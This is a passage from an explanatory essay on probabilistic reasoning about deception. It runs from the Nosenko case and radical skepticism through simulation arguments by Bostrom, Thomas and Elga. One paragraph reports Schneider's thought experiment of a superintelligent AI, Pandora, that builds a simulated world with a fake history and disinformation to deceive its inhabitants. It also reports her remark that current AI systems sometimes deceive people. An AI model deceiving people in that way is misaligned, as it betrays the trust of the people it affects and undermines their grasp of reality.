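Before looking at new evidence, a suspicious person can write down which results would lower the suspicion and by how much. The Soviet division could have recorded in 1964 how many of Nosenko's leads it expected to expose active agents if the KGB had sent him, and how many if it hadn't. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who can't name a result that would lower the suspicion has no grounds to let any result raise it. The written record also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the theory implied an awkward result all along.

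The next check is to list the amendments and estimate the probability of each. For the warehouse, the viewer would ask what share of forgers who could fool an examiner would also have bribed the driver. The viewer should ask someone who doesn't know what the driver said, because an amendment seems more natural once the hypothesis needs it. The innocent explanation needs its own list. The estimates will be rough, but if the deception hypothesis needs five more amendments than its rival, each with a probability of about one half, its odds should fall by a factor of about 32.

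The decision should also depend on how much harm each error would do. If trusting a plant would do four times as much harm as rejecting a genuine source, rejection is the better choice whenever the probability of a plant is above 20%, so a service may rightly turn away someone who is probably genuine. But the harms differ from one decision to another. Sharing secrets with Nosenko would have been dangerous if he was a plant, while searching the embassy walls where he said the microphones were risked only repair bills and some disruption. Locking him up for years did him serious harm if he was genuine, and an analysis that considered only the damage a mole might do left that harm out.

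These harms should affect what people do about a suspicion, not how likely they think it is to be true. The damage a mole could cause was a good reason to search for one even if there was only a small chance that one existed, but it did not make Nosenko any more likely to be a plant.

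## Priors when all experience might be fabricated

Writing down which results would lower a suspicion helps only if some result could lower it. Someone who suspects a single forger can name such a result, for example a stock count that shows a load has gone. But suppose one deceiver produces the stock count, the books and the driver as well as the footage, and makes them all look just as they would in an ordinary world. No result can then raise or lower the suspicion, so its strength depends entirely on how probable the deceiver was at the start.

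### Why the odds never change

Let W be the hypothesis that the world is ordinary and roughly as it appears, and let F be the hypothesis that a deceiver fabricates everything a person experiences. Suppose W and F give every possible course of experience the same probability. The likelihood ratio for any experience E is then 1, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds as they were:

P(W | E) / P(F | E) = P(W) / P(F)

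This is exact undetectability, extended from one camera to a whole life. People never get any evidence for or against F, however long they live.

They can still learn a lot about other things. Suppose the fabricated world contains no lorries, only appearances of them. The next table shows what the warehouse viewer should believe after seeing a lorry on the honest-looking camera, for several priors on F. Its last column gives the chance that a stock count, which is right 95% of the time, will then seem to show a load missing.

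| Prior for a fabricated world | Real departure, before the footage | Real departure, after the footage | Stock count will seem to show a missing load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% | 87% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 90% | 87% |
| 10% | 9% | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 87% |

In every row, the footage makes a real departure about nine times as probable as it was before. The prior for F only caps that probability. The last column is the same in every row because two hypotheses that assign the same probability to every course of experience also give the same predictions about what comes next. A viewer who gives F a probability of one half therefore expects to see the same things as a viewer with no doubts.

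Evidence also makes some claims within F more likely than others. If the screen shows a lorry every night for a month, the viewer should think it more likely that, if W is true, the warehouse is busy, and that, if F is true, the deceiver's script contains a busy warehouse.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged, so someone who started at a million to one in favour of W is still at a million to one. A skeptic who argues that nobody has a reason to prefer W, since no experience favours it, also has to show that the odds shouldn't have started so high.

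### Trusting experience without a prior case

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) holds that we can trust our senses without first arguing against the skeptic. He calls this view dogmatism. When someone seems to see a hand, the experience itself gives them some justification for believing that there is a hand, and this justification doesn't depend on having a reason to believe anything else. They don't first need evidence that their eyes are reliable or that no demon is deceiving them, though a reason to suspect a trick would defeat the justification.

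Most justification is indirect. A driver who sees the fuel gauge pointing to "E" has reason to believe the tank is empty only because he has reason to believe the gauge reads "E". In Pryor's view, beliefs about things we seem to see directly don't need this kind of support.

Pryor reconstructs the skeptic's argument from two premises. The first is that any reason we have to think no demon is deceiving us comes partly from perception, such as seeing hands and tables around us. The second is that perception can justify a belief only if we already have a reason, independent of perception, to think no demon is deceiving us. If both are true, perception justifies nothing. Pryor accepts the first for the sake of argument and rejects the second.

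Barry Stroud argued that Descartes could never establish that he was awake, because he might be dreaming any test he performed. Pryor replies that this follows only if Descartes has to know he is awake before he can know anything by perception. If he only has to know both that he is awake and what he perceives, he might come to know them together.

### White's objection

White's *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) argues that an experience can't justify a belief unless the person has independent justification for rejecting the skeptical alternatives. One of his arguments uses only the rules of probability. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* illustrates it with a version of White's example, in which someone goes to sleep knowing that another person will draw one of three cards at random and follow its instructions. The first card's instructions are to replace the sleeper's hands with perfect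 fakes, the second's are to leave them alone, and the third's are to cut them off and leave the stumps. The sleeper wakes up and seems to see hands.

That rules out the stumps, so the probabilities of real hands and fake hands both rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The sleeper was 2/3 confident of not having fake hands and is now only 1/2 confident. The perfect forger likewise became more probable when the examiner found nothing.

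Let h be "I have hands", e "I seem to see hands" and f "I have no hands, but something makes me seem to see them". The general argument has three steps:

1. If f is true, e is certain, so learning e can't make f less probable: P(f | e) ≥ P(f).
2. Real hands rule out f, so h can't be more probable than the denial of f: P(h | e) ≤ 1 − P(f | e).
3. Therefore P(h | e) ≤ 1 − P(f).

Anyone who ends up 99.9% confident of having hands must have been at least 99.9% confident, before looking, that they wouldn't be handless and fooled into thinking they had hands. Pryor said that we don't need justification for rejecting such hypotheses beforehand, but the calculation suggests that we do.

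The experience can still be good evidence. In an example from *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, a table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light is red with probability 1/3. Suppose a red table always looks red, and a white table looks red only in red light. If the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 50% to 75%. The probability of the only possible illusion, a white table in red light, also rises, from 17% to 25%.

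### Replies on Pryor's behalf

Nico Silins accepts White's inequality but argues that it doesn't threaten dogmatism. A justification can require a condition without resting on it. Whenever I have reason to believe I see a hand, I also have reason to believe that I exist, but my belief in the hand isn't based on my belief that I exist. Moretti finds this unconvincing because White's inequality sets a numerical limit on how confident one can become that there is a hand, and the most natural explanation of that limit is that this confidence does depend on confidence that the hand isn't a fake.

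Moretti replies that White used the wrong evidence. White's calculation updates on the belief "I seem to see a hand", but for a dogmatist the evidence is the experience itself, which presents a hand. The hypothesis that the hand is fake would explain why someone seems to see one, but the experience represents the hand as real and so counts against that hypothesis.

Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, objects that no Bayesian model can update on an experience, only on a change in the probability of some claim. Something outside the model has to produce the first change, and Bayes's rule then determines the consequences. Miller proposes that a dogmatist start by raising the probability of h itself, "I have hands", and not only that of e. Since h is incompatible with f, raising the probability of h enough lowers that of f, and White's limit no longer applies. He recommends Richard Jeffrey's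 version of the updating rule, which allows the probability of h to rise to, say, 95%. The stricter version would make h certain, and later evidence of a trick could hardly ever lower its probability again.

The reply shows that dogmatism is consistent with the formal rules, but the rules don't say how far to raise h. Suppose the sleeper plans to become 95% confident of having hands if they seem to have them on waking. They expect this to happen two times in three, so their average future confidence is 63%, but their present confidence is only 33%. The plan therefore violates conservation of expected evidence. A dogmatist can say that knowing about the cards defeats the usual justification, and Miller allows that such background knowledge may limit the first change. But the same problem arises without cards for anyone who gives f a definite probability and can foresee how they will respond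 to the experience.

Other replies therefore change the theory of probability. According to Moretti, Brian Weatherson uses imprecise probabilities with a different updating rule. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, turn to intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false, though a slightly altered objection may survive the change. *On having no reason* argues that a single number can't distinguish having a reason from having none. Someone who doesn't know a card game may give each outcome an equal probability, then learn the rules and find that those odds were right. The numbers haven't changed, but the player now has a reason for them. Similarly, experience might supply a reason to reject a skeptical hypothesis without making it less probable. Having a reason may be what matters for justification, but the card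 player would bet the same amount before and after learning the rules.

Accepting White's conclusion needn't lead to skepticism. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright, 2007) describes a position on which experience counts as evidence about our surroundings only if we take for granted a material world that our senses broadly reveal. This position becomes skeptical only if we add that we must justify that assumption by first justifying particular beliefs about our surroundings, and we might instead be entitled to it without evidence.

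In terms of probability, such an entitlement amounts to a high prior for W. Moretti suggests that if simplicity and similar virtues can help set priors, dogmatism probably adds nothing to the case against the skeptic, because the priors would already be enough to answer the skeptic.

### Whether the ordinary world is the better explanation

Many philosophers from John Locke onwards have argued that we should believe in the ordinary world because it best explains our experience. In 1990, Jonathan Vogel developed this argument against a skeptic whose rival explanation replaces every ordinary object with a counterpart inside a computer. The ordinary explanation needs fewer rules. Two physical crates can't fill the same space because of what it is to fill a space. But the computer's records of two crates could contain the same location, so the skeptic needs an extra rule to prevent this, and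 similar rules for everything else that follows from an object's having a shape and a place.

The reply is less effective against a skeptic who says that the scientist has programmed a full set of physical laws, including laws of space. The reply then depends on how improbable such a program is.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, tries to show that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is very improbable. He distinguishes two versions of it. In the broad version, scientists are giving a brain some experiences or other, while in the narrow version the experiences are just like those of a normal life.

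Broad versions of the hypothesis that a machine is feeding a brain all its experiences predict almost nothing about what those experiences would be like. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours and repeated this 200 times. Every picture looked like static. If all the experiences that a machine could give a brain were equally likely, the brain would almost certainly experience a similar mess. Our experiences are coherent, which is strong evidence against the broad hypothesis.

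A skeptic can reply that scientists don't choose experiences at random. Huemer suggests that they might want to give the brain pleasure, a sensation of purple, a work of art or a preview of their own future, but he sees little reason for them to simulate "a bland, ordinary life in the early twenty-first century". He adds that they would need equipment that never visibly fails and programmers who never leave a noticeable bug.

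The skeptic might object that an ordinary world could have been chaotic too, and that accurate perception of chaos would also look like static. Huemer therefore adds lasting objects and laws of nature to the ordinary hypothesis. He thinks the comparison is still fair because the vat hypothesis needs them too, to account for the vat, the brain and the computer. In the ordinary world we perceive these objects, so their stability makes our experience stable. The brain doesn't perceive the vat, so the vat's stability doesn't make the brain's experience coherent.

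The narrow version of the vat hypothesis, which has coherence built in, predicts our experience perfectly but has a lower prior. Suppose each broad hypothesis has a prior of 10%, and experience would be coherent half the time in an ordinary world and one time in a thousand in a vat. Coherent experience then changes the odds from even to 500 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world. If the skeptic builds coherence into both hypotheses, their priors become 5% and 0.01%, so the odds start at 500 to 1 and coherent experience doesn't change them. Narrowing the hypothesis lowers its prior, just as the amendments that Nosenko's accusers made lowered the prior of theirs.

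Huemer compares the skeptic to someone who, in Newton's day, explained the planets' orbits by saying that God pushes each planet along. God could have pushed them along any path, or changed the path at any time, so the observed orbits give this theory very little support. A theory that could explain only experiences like ours might deserve to be taken seriously, as Copernicus's theory did, but it would then be a rival scientific theory rather than a general reason for doubt.

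### Testing Huemer's use of indifference

Both of Huemer's calculations rely on an indifference principle, a rule that gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour one over another. Such rules can give conflicting answers. He discusses a journey of 100 miles that took between one and two hours, at a speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour. The chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if every duration is equally likely, but 2/3 if every speed is. He favours 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, and he thinks we should apply indifference to the quantity that explains the other.

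By that standard, it shouldn't be applied to the random pixels, as he agrees, because the scientists' aims and abilities explain the pictures. He says the choice doesn't matter, since the ordinary world is favoured either way. But he doesn't estimate how strongly it is favoured, which matters a great deal. If one scientist in ten has a suitable purpose, one in ten of those has good enough equipment and one in ten of those has the skill, the chance of coherent experience is one in a thousand. But people able to keep a brain alive and feed it a lifetime of experience might nearly all have the equipment and the skill. If half of them also wanted a coherent world, the chance would be about one half, and coherent experience would no longer favour the ordinary world.

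Counting purposes is also unreliable, because "simulating the past" might be one purpose or a thousand, depending on how finely we divide it. And if one project simulated a billion ordinary lives while a hundred others each produced a single purple vision, nearly all fabricated minds would have ordinary lives, even though most projects produced purple visions.

The argument is weaker still against a being who wants to deceive. A demon who wants his victim to believe in an external world will give the victim coherent experience, because static would deceive nobody, and he has no equipment that might fail. Anyone who suspects such a demon has to estimate how probable it is that he exists and takes the trouble, and can't do so by treating all possible pictures or purposes as equally likely. Huemer has shown that a skeptical hypothesis becomes less probable when it is made specific enough to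 predict coherent experience, but he hasn't shown that the drop is always enormous.

### How far simplicity helps

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, considers only hypotheses that entail our exact evidence, so that evidence cannot change the odds between them. He asks whether reasonable rules for setting priors favour the ordinary world, and takes two arguments from Huemer's earlier work on simplicity.

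The first starts from the fact that anything has a simplest theory but no most complex one, because something can always be added. Bradley arranges worlds by layers. A world at level 1 contains no simulations, one at level 2 contains a simulation, one at level 3 contains a simulation within a simulation, and so on without end. (Demons can form layers too, if a greater demon deceives each one.) The probabilities must add up to 1, so infinitely many levels can't all be equally probable. A peak at a middle level, such as level 7, would be arbitrary. The probability should therefore be highest at level 1 and fall from there.

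That ranking doesn't determine how steeply the probability falls from one level to the next. If each level were half as probable as the one before, level 1 would have a probability of 50%. If each were nine tenths as probable, level 1 would have 10%, level 2 would have 9%, and all the levels above level 1 would together have 90%. Bradley thinks the simulated possibilities together would be more probable than the ordinary world.

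His second argument is that complicated theories come in more versions than simple ones. Suppose a simple theory with three versions and a complicated theory with five each get a total probability of 1/2. Each version of the simple theory then has a probability of 1/6, and each version of the complicated one has 1/10. Skeptical hypotheses have more versions because they include the apparent world and something else. For example, Newton's laws may or may not hold in a single world, which makes two possibilities, but with two worlds there are four.

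This favours any particular ordinary world over any particular fabricated one, but each group as a whole still has a probability of 1/2. A person who wants to know whether they are deceived at all cares about the groups, much as a lottery player cares about the chance of losing and not about which ticket wins.

Bradley also applies the two arguments to Hans Reichenbach's story about people who live inside a huge cube with translucent walls. Birds fly outside, casting shadows on the ceiling and, by way of mirrors, on one wall. When two shadows move together, the people could suppose that one bird casts both or that each shadow has its own bird. The first explanation involves fewer things and leaves fewer ways to fill in its details, so both arguments favour it. But a demon who produces every experience is also a single cause. The ordinary world counts as simpler than the demon only if we include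 the detail in the demon's plan, which must specify everything that seems to happen.

Bradley concludes that simplicity favours the ordinary world, but only weakly, and that skepticism remains a serious alternative. He sets aside Huemer's argument from coherent experience, so his conclusion covers only simplicity. But when a hypothesis entails coherent experience, the improbability of that experience becomes part of the hypothesis's prior, as the example of 5% and 0.01% showed. If Huemer's argument has any force, the prior for the ordinary world should be higher than simplicity alone would make it.

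### Whether a perfect simulation would deceive anyone

So far F has been a world without lorries. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that a complete simulation would have lorries in it. He agrees that we can't know we aren't in a simulation, but he thinks most of our ordinary beliefs would be true even if we were.

His reason is a form of structuralism about the physical world. Physics describes what things do and how they relate to one another, not what they are made of underneath. If patterns of bits in a computer stand in the same relations as particles do in an ordinary world, then in Chalmers's view those patterns are particles, and a suitable arrangement of them is a lorry. Schneider quotes him as saying that a spoon in such a world is "a digital spoon". The inhabitants of the simulation would have discovered that lorries consist of bits, much as people once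 discovered that solid tables are mostly empty space.

If he is right, total fabrication of this kind doesn't weaken the warehouse footage as evidence. The footage makes a departure 91% probable in an ordinary world and just as probable in a simulated one, so the viewer should be 91% confident whatever the prior for a simulation. The viewer still can't update the odds between W and F, but no longer needs to know them to judge whether a lorry left.

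The argument requires something in the computer to behave like a lorry all the time. A program that draws a lorry on the viewer's screen and calculates nothing about the warehouse contains no digital lorry, so the viewer would still be wrong. The argument also doesn't cover someone who grew up in an ordinary world and whose brain went into a vat last night, because her word "lorry" refers to the lorries she grew up with, and none of them is there.

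Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, accepts that simulated things are real but denies that this removes the threat. She imagines a superintelligent AI, Pandora, who builds a simulated world to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives it laws unlike those of her own world, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills it with AI systems that spread disinformation. Schneider argues that "real" has two meanings, so a thing can exist, as a digital spoon does, and still not be as people believe it to be.

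If Pandora's people believe only that certain laws govern the world around them, their belief is true, even if other laws hold where Pandora lives. But her fake history does deceive them. If she started the simulation last century, their beliefs about the Roman Empire are false, even if their spoons are real. Structuralism can therefore show that beliefs about lorries are true without showing the same for beliefs about the past or other people's intentions.

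Schneider also argues that we should take such a world seriously if we accept that we are probably in a simulation. She reasons that other civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, so the most capable builders would probably be superintelligent AIs, and that present AI systems sometimes deceive people. She adds that the probability may not reach 10%. But her evidence about planets, ageing civilisations and AI comes from inside the world that may be fabricated. If someone like Pandora made that world as unlike her own as possible, we can learn little from it about who builds simulations. The argument is more useful if we assume that the builders' world resembles ours, but that assumption already makes Pandora less likely.

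### If nothing makes one prior correct

Huemer and Bradley both assume that rational priors must satisfy more than the rules of probability. Many Bayesians deny this and hold that someone who starts by assigning a 90% probability to total fabrication makes no mistake as long as their probabilities are consistent.

People with different priors usually move towards each other as they share evidence, but with frozen odds they never do. Bradley thinks that having no limits on priors is unacceptable, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we could then condemn a lunatic who believes he is a poached egg "solely on the ground that he is in a minority". Huemer argues that some judgements of probability can't come from observation. To conclude from a series of tosses that a coin is fair, a person must already judge that the tosses support that conclusion. If another observation had to justify that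 judgement, the person would first have to judge that this observation supports it, and so on, so the chain has to end in a judgement that doesn't rest on observation. This is a reason to think that such judgements exist, but it doesn't show that any of them is about brains in vats.

If there are no objective limits on priors, the skeptic's argument fails too, because saying that we *ought* to doubt the ordinary world implies that some priors are better than others. Huemer replies similarly to those who think nobody can ever know such probabilities. He argues that being unable to say how probable our ordinary beliefs are doesn't show that they are improbable.

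People who reject objective limits on priors can still reason badly about fabrication. They shouldn't grow more suspicious each time something strange happens if they thought a deceiver was no more likely than an ordinary world to produce it. They also have to stand by their expectations of what a deceiver would do. If they expected many fabricated worlds to contain obvious glitches by now and have never seen one, fabrication should become less probable, just as the forger became less probable with each amendment.

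## Simulation arguments and the credence they recommend

Philosophers who appeal to simplicity or coherence disagree about how probable a fabricated world is. Simulation arguments are attempts to estimate this probability by counting people. According to the simulation hypothesis, a computation in some other world produces us and our surroundings. If most people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations, the argument goes, each of us should have a high credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that we do too. Anyone running such a simulation would be well placed to deceive the people in it but needn't do so, and on Chalmers's view most everyday beliefs would still be true in a simulation.

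### Bostrom's three alternatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument of this kind in 2003. It concerns "posthuman" civilisations, which have developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible, and "ancestor simulations", in which such a civilisation recreates its own history in enough detail for the simulated brains to be conscious. As Bostrom and Kulczycki restate it in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), at least one of three claims must be true:

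1. Humans will very probably die out before reaching a posthuman stage.
2. Only an extremely small fraction of posthuman civilisations want to run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument depends on how cheap simulations could be. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. He then calculated the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

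f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

Here p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, N is the average number of ancestor simulations a posthuman civilisation runs, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, 1% of those want to run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then N is 10,000, pN is 1,000 and f is 99.9%. If each still runs a million, f falls below 1% only if no more than about one civilisation in 100 million both becomes posthuman and wants to run simulations. Either the fraction that become posthuman or the fraction of those that want to run simulations, or both, must then be about one in 10,000 or less, so rejecting the third claim means accepting one of the others.

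Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki corrected a mistake in the formula. It assumes that civilisations that run simulations have as many people in their early history as those that don't. If one civilisation dies out after 10 million billion people have lived in it, and another becomes posthuman after only 100 billion and simulates its history 1,000 times, the formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated as 99.8%. The true fraction is about 1%.

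One of Bostrom and Kulczycki's two corrections assumes that these early populations don't differ in size by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. The number of possible simulations is so large that it would outweigh any smaller difference. In the example, running a billion simulations instead of 1,000 would bring the fraction back to 99.99%. The other correction counts only people at our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has one person with rank one billion, so it makes no difference how many people lived in the long-lasting civilisations. An unpublished draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, claims that both corrected versions still contain errors, and that vague words for large and small quantities make them seem more impressive than they are.

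To work out what a particular person should believe, Bostrom uses an indifference principle. If a fraction f of the people with experiences like mine live in simulations, and I have no other information about which of them I am, then my credence that I live in one should be f. He doesn't conclude that we probably live in a simulation, because he isn't confident that simulated people outnumber the rest. According to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom defends a probability of about 20%.

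### From a high ratio to a high expected ratio

Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning may still wonder how anyone could learn that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. The ratio depends on what happens in the world that nobody is simulating, and if we live in a simulation, we have never observed that world.

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids this problem with a different premise, about what I should expect if I am *not* in a simulation. In that case, my evidence about computers and human motives is about the unsimulated world, and I can use it to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated one. Thomas needs only the expected ratio to be high, meaning the average of the possible ratios weighted by their probabilities. It can be high even if there will probably be no simulations.

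In his example, someone who assumes they are not simulated thinks there is a 90% chance that no simulated people like them exist, and a 10% chance that 100 exist for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. This example has three possibilities to compare.

| Possibility | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations, and I'm not simulated | 9 | 8% |
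| 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and I'm not simulated | 1 | 1% |
| 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and I'm simulated | 100 | 91% |

The weights of 9 and 1 come from the 90% and 10%. The weight of 100 comes from indifference, since in a world with 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, I am 100 times as likely to be one of them. So the odds that I'm simulated are 100 to 10, the same as the expected ratio. Thomas proves that the odds are always at least as high as the expected ratio. They can be higher, because there may also be worlds in which everyone like me is simulated.

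The result depends heavily on what the 10% means. Someone might give the world with many simulations a 10% chance without first assuming that they aren't simulated. Their credence in being simulated would then be 0.1 × 100/101, or about 10% instead of 91%. But they would have to accept that if they learned they weren't simulated, the chance of the world with many simulations should fall to 0.1%. Thomas's reading seems more natural if the 10% comes from studying our own technology, because we would be learning what our descendants might do if this is the ground level. But his reading has the odd consequence that the world with many simulations, which had a 10% chance on the assumption that I'm not simulated, has a 92% chance once I drop that assumption.

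The expected ratio is also hard to estimate, because it can depend almost entirely on unlikely extremes. A one in a million chance of a trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one is enough to make the expected ratio a million. Nobody knows how to tell that chance from one in a trillion, which would make the expected ratio 1.

Thomas also has to choose a reference class, the group within which he counts simulated and unsimulated people. He suggests people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. If the class is much broader, I may have evidence that sets me apart from its simulated members. For example, our universe appears to be vast and mostly lifeless. A simulator could save effort by creating only the inhabited part and making the rest *appear* to exist, so if I know that the universe really is vast, I have evidence against being simulated. But a class defined by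 every detail of my life may contain hardly any simulated people.

An earlier version of the paper, *Simulation expectation* (Thomas 2021), shows how much such evidence matters. If the evidence changes the odds that I'm simulated by a factor of α and leaves the expected ratio unchanged, the odds are at least α times the expected ratio. If α is 1/50, an expected ratio of 10 guarantees odds of only 1 to 5, but an expected ratio of a million still guarantees 20,000 to 1. Thomas also doubts that we know the universe is vast, rather than only that it looks vast. If most people to whom it looks vast are in small simulations, its looking vast may not be enough for us to know that it is. He admits he has no compelling argument for this reply.

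### If we found or built simulations

Suppose I discover a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds. Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have claimed that this should make me confident I'm simulated. Thomas disagrees, because most simulated worlds probably don't contain simulations of their own.

In his illustration, the ground level contains 100 simulated worlds, and each of these contains 100 more, which contain none. That makes 10,101 worlds in total. Before the discovery, if I consider myself equally likely to be in any of them, the odds that I'm simulated are 10,100 to 1. Finding the laboratory rules out the 10,000 innermost worlds, since they contain no simulations. Of the 101 worlds that remain, 100 are simulated, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

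I would still be almost certain that I was simulated, but less certain than before. I might also learn from the discovery that simulation is possible, which could raise the odds for someone who had doubted it. If I can't see what the computers are doing, I learn only that there *appear* to be simulations. I then have to ask whether that appearance is more likely in a simulated world than at the ground level, and Thomas sees no reason why it would be.

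### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

All these calculations assume that I should be indifferent about which person I am. Elga (2002), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends this assumption with a story about an adversary who exploits it. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defence Force. The force has made a perfect duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including receiving this message. The force threatens to torture Dup unless he surrenders.

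Elga argues that once Dr. Evil is sure Dup exists, he should think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil might object that he knows who he is, so the threat concerns somebody else, but Dup would reason in the same way and be wrong.

This conclusion is about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when you are rather than what the world as a whole is like. Dr. Evil can dismiss an ordinary skeptical hypothesis, such as that he is the only person who exists and a demon is deceiving him, by giving such worlds a low prior. He can't dismiss the possibility that he is Dup this way, because he already believes that Dup exists.

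The Philosophy Defence Force has changed Dr. Evil's credence by sending him a message, without tampering with anything else he observes. It doesn't need to make a duplicate, as long as he believes that it did. If he is 20% confident that the message is true, then by Elga's principle he should be 10% confident that he is Dup. An adversary could push his credence higher by claiming to have made 99 duplicates, but Dr. Evil might find that harder to believe.

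Elga supports the principle with thought experiments about a man called Al. While Al is asleep, experimenters toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. They then let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. His conclusion holds only if the person who wakes would have thought himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate before he knew that just one of them would wake.

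Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that Elga's reasoning is circular. Suppose the person who wakes would otherwise have been 80% confident of being Al. Since Al wakes only after heads, being awake raises his probability of heads from 10% to 31%. A critic of indifference can therefore say that waking is evidence about the coin. When Elga denies this, he already assumes that the two identities are equally likely.

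One of the further objections Weatherson (2005) makes in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* is that indifference confuses uncertainty with risk. A bet on a fair coin involves risk because the coin has a known chance of landing heads, whereas Dr. Evil knows of no random process that made him one man or the other. According to Thomas, Weatherson holds that such self-locating probabilities are often imprecise, so Dr. Evil might have no definite credence that he is Dup.

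Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to give incoherent results in paradoxical cases. Infinite populations are an obvious example, because infinitely many duplicates can't all have the same probability, just as Bradley's levels of simulations within simulations can't. Thomas, Bostrom and Kulczycki all avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of people.

Weatherson also objects to Elga's concept of evidence. Elga compares people whose experiences are indistinguishable, but some philosophers count facts about the world as evidence too. Leite, for example, says that a demon's victim has different evidence from everyone else. On that view, Dr. Evil's evidence may include the fact that he remembers building the battlestation, whereas Dup only seems to remember building it. *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson's earlier reply to Bostrom, similarly argues that people with particular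 information about whether they belong to a group should use that information instead of the proportion of people who belong to it. Bostrom can reply that his principle covers only people who have no such information. He and Weatherson then disagree about whether seeing one's own hands counts as information of this kind, and counting simulations won't settle that.

### Physics that undermines itself

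Bostrom's argument, like Schneider's about who would build simulations, relies on evidence from inside a world that may itself be simulated. Bostrom's evidence is the physics of how much computing is possible. Birch argues in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* that there is no good reason to believe Bostrom's conclusion, because Bostrom trusts experience about the limits of computing but doubts it about whether our world is simulated.

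Thomas's version is less open to this objection because he uses the physics only on the assumption that we aren't simulated. If that assumption is true, the physics is reliable, and it leads to high odds that the assumption is false. The argument is a little like a proof by contradiction, although its conclusion is only probable. Anyone who resists it has to reject indifference, the choice of reference class or the estimated ratio.

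A similar problem arises in cosmology. According to some theories, the universe is so large that random fluctuations will produce almost every possible arrangement of matter many times. Some of these would be Boltzmann brains, conscious for at least a moment, with false memories of a normal life. In *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, Elga (2024) explains that on such a theory most beings in exactly your mental state are Boltzmann brains. By indifference, you should then be almost as confident that you are a Boltzmann brain as that the theory is true.

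But a Boltzmann brain's memories of astronomy are random, so if you are one, you have no reason to believe the theory. The physicist Sean Carroll therefore proposes giving such theories a prior of zero, or very close to it. He argues that it makes sense to reject a theory at the outset if it implies that we can't trust science.

Elga worries that this proposal should also apply to large numbers of misled people in simulations, whom we might one day be able to create. Suppose engineers build sensors that will start vast numbers of such simulations if, and only if, there is ever a nuclear war. Someone who has practically ruled out a world full of misled people must expect either that something will mysteriously stop the engineers or that there will never be a nuclear war. Neither expectation is reasonable. Carroll could instead give a low prior to every theory on which misled people *might*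 exist, but that would rule out many worlds in which nobody ever creates them.

Sinan Dogramaci suggests a different reply. If someone tells me that I have taken a drug that makes people hallucinate apples, I should doubt the apple I seem to see. My reason for believing in the drug doesn't depend on the apple. My reason for believing in Boltzmann brains, however, depends entirely on science, so it can't be a reason to reject that science. Dogramaci concludes that I can keep believing that I'm an ordinary human, even if the universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

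Elga tests this with another drug. You swallow a pill from a bottle without reading the label. When you look, the label seems to say that the pill is Labelscramble, which makes people see random text on labels. You can conclude that you've taken it, even though you couldn't trust your reading of the label if you had. Suppose people see random text 90% of the time if they've taken Labelscramble and 1% of the time if they haven't. Elga assumes that the label is accurate and that you either read it correctly or see random text. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you will see its name only if the random text happens to spell it, so seeing it multiplies the odds that you've taken it by at least 90. Evidence can therefore support the conclusion that its own source is unreliable, as long as you know how likely that evidence was on each hypothesis.

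If you also suspect that somebody mislabelled the bottle or that the drug doesn't work as described, you should conclude only that something odd is going on. Elga thinks that evidence for Boltzmann brains might similarly make you confident that something is badly wrong with your picture of the world, but not that you are a Boltzmann brain. You could be in a simulation, science could be on the wrong track, or your memories could be false. Concluding that something is badly wrong seems almost as unacceptable as concluding that you are a Boltzmann brain.

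Elga considers treating your own faculties like a witness you no longer trust. You stop accepting what the witness says and update only on the fact that the witness said it. This works for a single doubtful memory, but for Boltzmann brains you would have to set aside nearly all your memories and scientific beliefs at once, then work out what probabilities remain. Elga doubts that anyone can do this precisely enough to get an answer, and tentatively concludes that self-undermining doesn't solve the problem.

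### Schwarz's case against indifference

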